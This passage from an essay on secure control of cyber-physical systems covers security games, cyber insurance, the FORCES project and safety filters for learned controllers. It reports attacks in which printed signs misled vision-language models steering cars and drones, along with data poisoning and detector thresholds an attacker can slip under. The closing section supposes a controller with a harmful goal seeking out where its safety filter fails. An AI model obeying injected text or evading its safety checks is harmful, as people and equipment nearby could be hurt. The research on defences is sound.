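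The game treats lost messages as random events with a fixed probability, not as the well-timed jamming that Sastry had warned about in his 2008 papers, so it may well underestimate the value of security. Schwartz's later version partly corrects this by letting players choose whether to become attackers or defenders. It predicts that defenders spend less on security as attackers become more numerous, because protecting one's own system achieves less when attacks keep arriving through other players' systems.

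### Cyber insurance

Insurance can reduce how much operators spend on security, although it might seem a way to make them pay for the risks they take. Schwartz and Sastry proposed a framework for it in 2014, and Schwartz presented further joint work in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Cyber-(Physical) Insurance Contracts* (2017). In their model, operators choose one of the contracts on offer, or none, and then decide how much to spend on security. For any given level of security in the rest of the network, an insured operator spends strictly less than an uninsured one. This is an example of moral hazard, in which people take less care when someone else bears part of the loss.

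In the original two-operator example, suppose an insurer repays half of any running cost above 10 and cannot see whether its customer has secured its system. An operator that secures its system next to an unsecured neighbour still cuts the running cost by 8, but now keeps only 4 of that saving, so insurance would make the under-investment worse. Insurers usually respond by leaving the customer with part of the loss, and Schwartz showed that such a deductible is optimal when insurers cannot observe the customer's care.

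Zhang and Zhu (2017), in *Attack-Aware Cyber Insurance of Interdependent Computer Networks*, were more optimistic. They modelled the user, the attacker and the insurer together, and argued that an effective policy can reduce successful attacks by rewarding preventive measures. The two positions are compatible if the insurer can verify those measures and charge less for them, but in 2017 it was doubtful that insurers could. Schwartz described pricing as ad hoc, and the market had grown much more slowly than expected. A forecast considered conservative predicted premiums of $2.5 billion for 2005, but American premiums were only $0.45 billion in 2008 and did not reach $2.5 billion until about 2015.

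### FORCES

The game became part of FORCES (Foundations of Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems), a larger project led by Sastry that brought together Berkeley, MIT, Vanderbilt and the University of Michigan. Vanderbilt University's *$9M NSF grant to help Vanderbilt engineers expand frontier of cyber-physical systems* (2013) announced $9 million from the National Science Foundation over five years. The project page, *Foundations of Resilient CybEr-Physical Systems (FORCES)* (Sastry, 2015), lists the project's dates as April 2013 to March 2020.

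TRUST had employed economists alongside engineers, but FORCES aimed to design resilient control and economic incentives together, and to test the combination on electricity distribution and transport. At the launch meeting, Amin explained why using the Indian blackout of 2012, which left 620 million people without power. Weak, heavily loaded transmission lines and protection systems that operated wrongly were problems for control engineers. But utilities had also drawn more power than they were supposed to, and a better controller would not have changed their reasons for doing so.

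For roads, the plan was to combine traffic control with congestion charges. Amin illustrated the traffic control with an accident that blocked two lanes of a Californian freeway in November 2010. He estimated the delay at 120 vehicle-hours under normal control. Opening the carpool lane to everyone, limiting the flow from two on-ramps and redirecting some traffic to another exit would reduce it to 65. Also sending drivers down a parallel road would raise it to 75, because that road has its own traffic lights and queues.

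In a 2016 model of attackers and defenders, presented at a FORCES meeting, Schwartz proved that the best level of security for a whole network is strictly higher than the level its members choose. She also calculated how security and the number of attackers changed with the size of the loss and the strength of the connections. Her numerical example had 500 network members, each worth 100 units, who could lose up to 50 in a breach and had a 20 per cent chance of being caught if they attacked. The model could help a regulator compare a minimum standard with technology that weakens the connections, though all the parameters were assumed rather than measured.

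A related paper, *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018), models attacks on traffic lights as a game. It credits a different National Science Foundation grant, but one of its authors, Xenofon Koutsoukos, was a FORCES investigator, and it builds on a 2016 study that he and Laszka wrote with Amin. In the game, the defender sets the sensitivity of a detector at each junction, the attacker changes the timing of a few lights, and the defender then retimes the rest. Safety hardware prevents the attacker from showing green in two conflicting directions, so the attacker aims to cause congestion.

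The researchers trained their detector on a month of simulated traffic at one junction. It detected a 4.4 per cent change in the signal schedule, a few seconds per cycle, after about an hour, and raised no false alarms in another simulated month. Subtler attacks lasted longer but blocked fewer cars in total. In simulated road networks, setting each detector's sensitivity separately led to much lower losses than using one setting everywhere. Finding the worst possible attack is computationally hard, but a quick search that added one junction at a time came within 5 per cent of it.

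These results are encouraging for a road authority, but the simulation used only one average rate for cars reaching the junction. Rush hours, roadworks and accidents would probably cause more false alarms. The game also has only one defender, who controls every light and bears every loss, so it does not address under-investment by separate operators.

In a 2021 retrospective on FORCES, Sastry called the project "among the most productive grants" he had been associated with. He listed partnerships with universities in the Philippines and Singapore, a degree track at MIT, and several later programmes, including a research institute funded by C3.ai and Microsoft. The list is good evidence of academic influence, but it includes no utility or road authority that changed its security spending. Sastry still treated the incentive problem as open, asking how to design systems with the lowest "price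 of anarchy", which he defined as the difference between the good of society and the Nash equilibrium. In the original two-operator example, that difference is 6.

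## What resilient control offers to autonomous systems that learn

FORCES led Sastry towards artificial intelligence through the C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute, a group of universities that Berkeley and the University of Illinois managed together. Sastry, its co-director, called it a "direct outgrowth of FORCES" in 2021. In December that year, the institute invited proposals for using AI to protect computer networks and critical infrastructure. Its press release, *C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute Announces Call for Proposals*, quoted Sastry as saying that AI and machine learning offer "the best opportunity to design robust defensive systems". The release gave no evidence for this claim, and one sponsor, C3 AI, had a commercial interest in it because it sells AI software to businesses. The company had promised the institute $57.25 million in cash over five years.

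The institute offered up to $10 million and, according to *C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute Announces Research Awards* (2022), awarded $6.5 million in March 2022. Each of the 24 funded projects received $100,000 to $700,000. Digital Futures' *C3.ai DTI Announces AI to Transform Cybersecurity and Secure Critical Infrastructure Awards* lists four of them, including one on power systems under cyberattack and one on identifying attacks on cyber-physical systems in real time. Only one of the thirteen topics in the call concerned AI that can itself withstand an attack. Most of the others treated AI as a tool for defenders, for example to find malware or spot intruders. Some money still went to the security of AI itself, since the University of Chicago's *Three UChicago CS Security Projects Receive Funding from C3.ai Institute* mentions work on vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems.

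In an April 2026 keynote on AI that controls machines, given in Drachten, the Netherlands, Sastry said that the physical world is "much more unforgiving than a chatbot" (IO+, *Beyond the chatbot*, 2026). A user can ask a chatbot to try again, but a robot's mistake can wreck expensive hardware or kill someone. Sastry argued for combining provable control theory, which sets firm safety limits, with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to handle situations that are hard to model. He calls this combination neurosymbolic reasoning. IO+'s report covers safety and trust but does not mention attacks, so the idea that his work on secure control carries over to machines that learn is an inference, not Sastry's claim.

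### A safe set around a learned controller

In a learning-enabled system, a trained model does some of the perception, prediction or control. Nobody can check every possible command from such a model in advance, so engineers can put a safety filter between the model and the actuators. The filter passes on any command that keeps the system safe and replaces the others. If it works, the safety guarantee does not depend on how the learned controller reaches its decisions.

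The filter has to look beyond the next step. In the earlier made-up system with commands limited to 1, a command could take the state from 4.5 to 6.4, which is inside the limit of 10 but past 5, beyond which no allowed command can bring it back. The filter must therefore keep the state between −5 and 5. The filter's parameters matter too. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked seven safety filters for humanoid robots and made all of them fail in some situations, because the guarantees held only when the parameters suited the task and the surroundings.

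A filter also needs an accurate estimate of the state, and a learned perception model may get it wrong. If the estimate can be off by 1, the filter has to treat an estimate of 4 as a possible 5. If the estimate is 0 but can be off by 4.9, no command is safe. Pushing the state down would be right if it were actually 4.9 but disastrous if it were −4.9, and doing nothing would let the state escape in either case.

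*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) describes a filter that accounts for such errors. The simulated aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second along a runway whose edges were 10 metres from the centre line. A neural network estimated its position and heading from small camera images. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.021, or about 2 per cent of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For each image, the filter bounds the estimates the network could have made from any image within that limit. It then adds the network's ordinary error to get a range of possible true positions, and checks the steering command against the worst of them.

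The attack took the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but the filter kept it on, even when the range of possible positions briefly extended past the edge. At that point the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, which was the safe direction from every position in the range. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, and the aircraft needed a new command every 0.1 seconds.

Rober and his co-authors proved that the filter keeps the system safe if the attack has a known limit and is weak enough for one direction of steering to be safe from every possible position. The network's ordinary error must also stay within a bound that engineers measure after training. That may be hard to ensure, because fog or an unfamiliar runway could cause errors that nobody measured. The method also scales badly, because the computation needed to find the safe states grows exponentially with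 the number of variables. The taxiing aircraft has only three variables.

### Misleading a camera without touching the network

A printed sign exceeds any limit on small pixel changes because it replaces part of the image. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues including Cárdenas (2025) used signs to mislead vehicles directed by vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. The 2008 definition of security concerned an attacker who interferes with signals inside the control system. Here the attacker only has to put something in front of the camera, and encryption and authentication don't protect against that.

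The researchers placed a second vehicle in front of a small robot car, so that the right decision was to stop. They photographed the scene with the car's camera, varying the light and the positions. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose to drive on in 4 per cent of cases. A printed sign telling it to proceed raised this to 88 per cent when the sign was on the vehicle ahead and 93 per cent when it stood to one side. For InternVL, a model with openly available weights, the figure rose from 17 per cent to 54 per cent with the sign on the vehicle and 42 per cent with it to one side. In one example, GPT-4o identified the risk of a collision if the car moved forward but still gave the sign as a reason to proceed.

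In a flight simulator, a drone had to choose between two roofs, one clear and one strewn with debris. It always landed on the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the other. It then landed among the debris in 92 per cent of runs. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But a self-driving car cannot ignore all text, because it has to obey road signs.

A safe set would help in some of these cases. A distance sensor and a minimum-gap rule would have stopped the robot car whatever the model's output. The roof case is harder, because someone would have to turn "free of debris" into a measurable limit, and the only sensor able to check it might be the same camera. In another test, a marked decoy led a drone's tracking software to pick the wrong car in about 92 per cent of images. Following the wrong car breaks no physical limit, so no safe set would have prevented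 it.

### Checking predictions when the model is learned

CUSUM would not detect these signs either, because the camera images show them accurately. The error comes from how the model interprets the images.

The detector can still catch false readings of position or speed, but learned perception widens the ordinary gap between prediction and reading. The allowance therefore has to grow, which lets an attacker alter readings by a larger amount without being detected. Suppose a car estimates its position in the lane from camera images, and the average gap is 0.1 metres in clear weather and 0.4 metres in heavy rain. An allowance just above 0.1 metres would soon cause false alarms in rain, but one just above 0.4 metres would let an attacker shift the estimate by roughly 0.4 metres on a clear day without being noticed, which might be enough to put the car over the line. Engineers could change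 the allowance with the weather, but then the car would need a trustworthy way to recognise rain.

Attackers can also corrupt the training data before the system goes into service. In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley distinguished this from attacks on a finished model in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Corrupted data can disable the detector as well as the controller. If engineers train the predictor and the perception model on the same corrupted records, both may make the same mistake, and no gap appears between their outputs.

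Even the allowance comes from data. Cárdenas and his co-authors could set it from simulated runs they knew were free of attacks, but an operator with only a real plant's logs cannot be so sure. This is a good reason to keep a predictor based on known physics, such as how far a car can move in a tenth of a second, even where a trained model is more accurate.

### Too little time for a person

Operators of the simplified reactor would have had hours to investigate an alarm. The autonomous race cars that Sastry's team programs reach 150 miles per hour. At that speed, if a person took control one second after an alarm, which would be quick, the car would already have travelled about 67 metres.

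Detection would also take time. CUSUM needed about eight readings to detect the halved pressure in the reactor. At ten readings a second, the car would travel another 54 metres during that delay. Designers could take readings more often or lower the threshold, but the extra false alarms could cause sudden braking, which is itself dangerous on a race track.

The reactor's fallback of running on predicted readings would not work for long in a car. If the predicted heading is wrong by one degree, the car drifts sideways by about 1.2 metres every second. Its model also cannot predict what the other cars will do. A car that brakes with a force equal to its own weight needs almost seven seconds and about 230 metres to stop from that speed. The fallback has to steer safely until the car stops, so it needs a source of information that the attack has not reached. The race cars carry radar and laser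 sensors as well as cameras, which should help if the attack has affected only one of them.

A controller can also learn to cope with attacks. *ARMOR* (2025) reports tests of a learned drone controller under five kinds of physical attack, including false GPS signals. An ordinary learned controller drifted off course under the GPS attack and crashed. The ARMOR controller completed 88 per cent of its missions on average and never crashed, even when a mission failed. This is close to the graceful degradation that Sastry called for in 2005. However, the tests do not guarantee that the controller can withstand other kinds of attack, whereas GUARDIAN's proof covers every attack that meets the proof's conditions.

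On ordinary roads, a driver may still have time to act. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on the perception of a widely used driver-assistance system. They found that timely action by the driver and by automatic safeguards was important in preventing accidents, but that these interventions could conflict. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which takes priority. Unlike the operators at Maroochy, who depended on their screens, a driver can see the road without relying on the compromised system. A remote supervisor who sees only what the car transmits would not have that advantage.

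### Attackers have AI tools too

AI has also made attacks faster and easier. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. None of the attacks was of a new kind, and the agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all of them, but they need little skill. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

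*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes an August warning from US agencies about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens industrial controllers, which run pumps and other machinery. The attackers were still doing reconnaissance, but the agencies thought they were probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

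If more attackers get in, keeping a plant safe while they are there becomes more important. AI may also make attacks like the one on the Gignac canal easier. The water thief there needed a detailed model of the flow and of the operators' diagnostics, and AI tools could help an outsider build one, although the August warning covers only help with breaking into controllers. Many owners do not know that their controllers are exposed, because an outside vendor created the connection. Subsidies for security would do little for operators who are unaware of the risk.

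### The system's own goals

These methods assume that someone has specified the safe set correctly, which is a large assumption for a system that moves among people. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Sastry, lists formal specification as one of the main challenges.

The methods also assume that the attacker is outside the system and that the controller is trustworthy. A safety filter can block a dangerous command whatever its cause, so it gives some protection if the learned controller is at fault. But the filter does not restrict what the controller does inside the safe set. A drone can fly to the wrong address without breaking any limit on height or speed, and a capable controller with a harmful goal might find the situations in which the filter fails. Secure control can limit the physical damage an AI system does, but it cannot show that the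 system's goals are sound.
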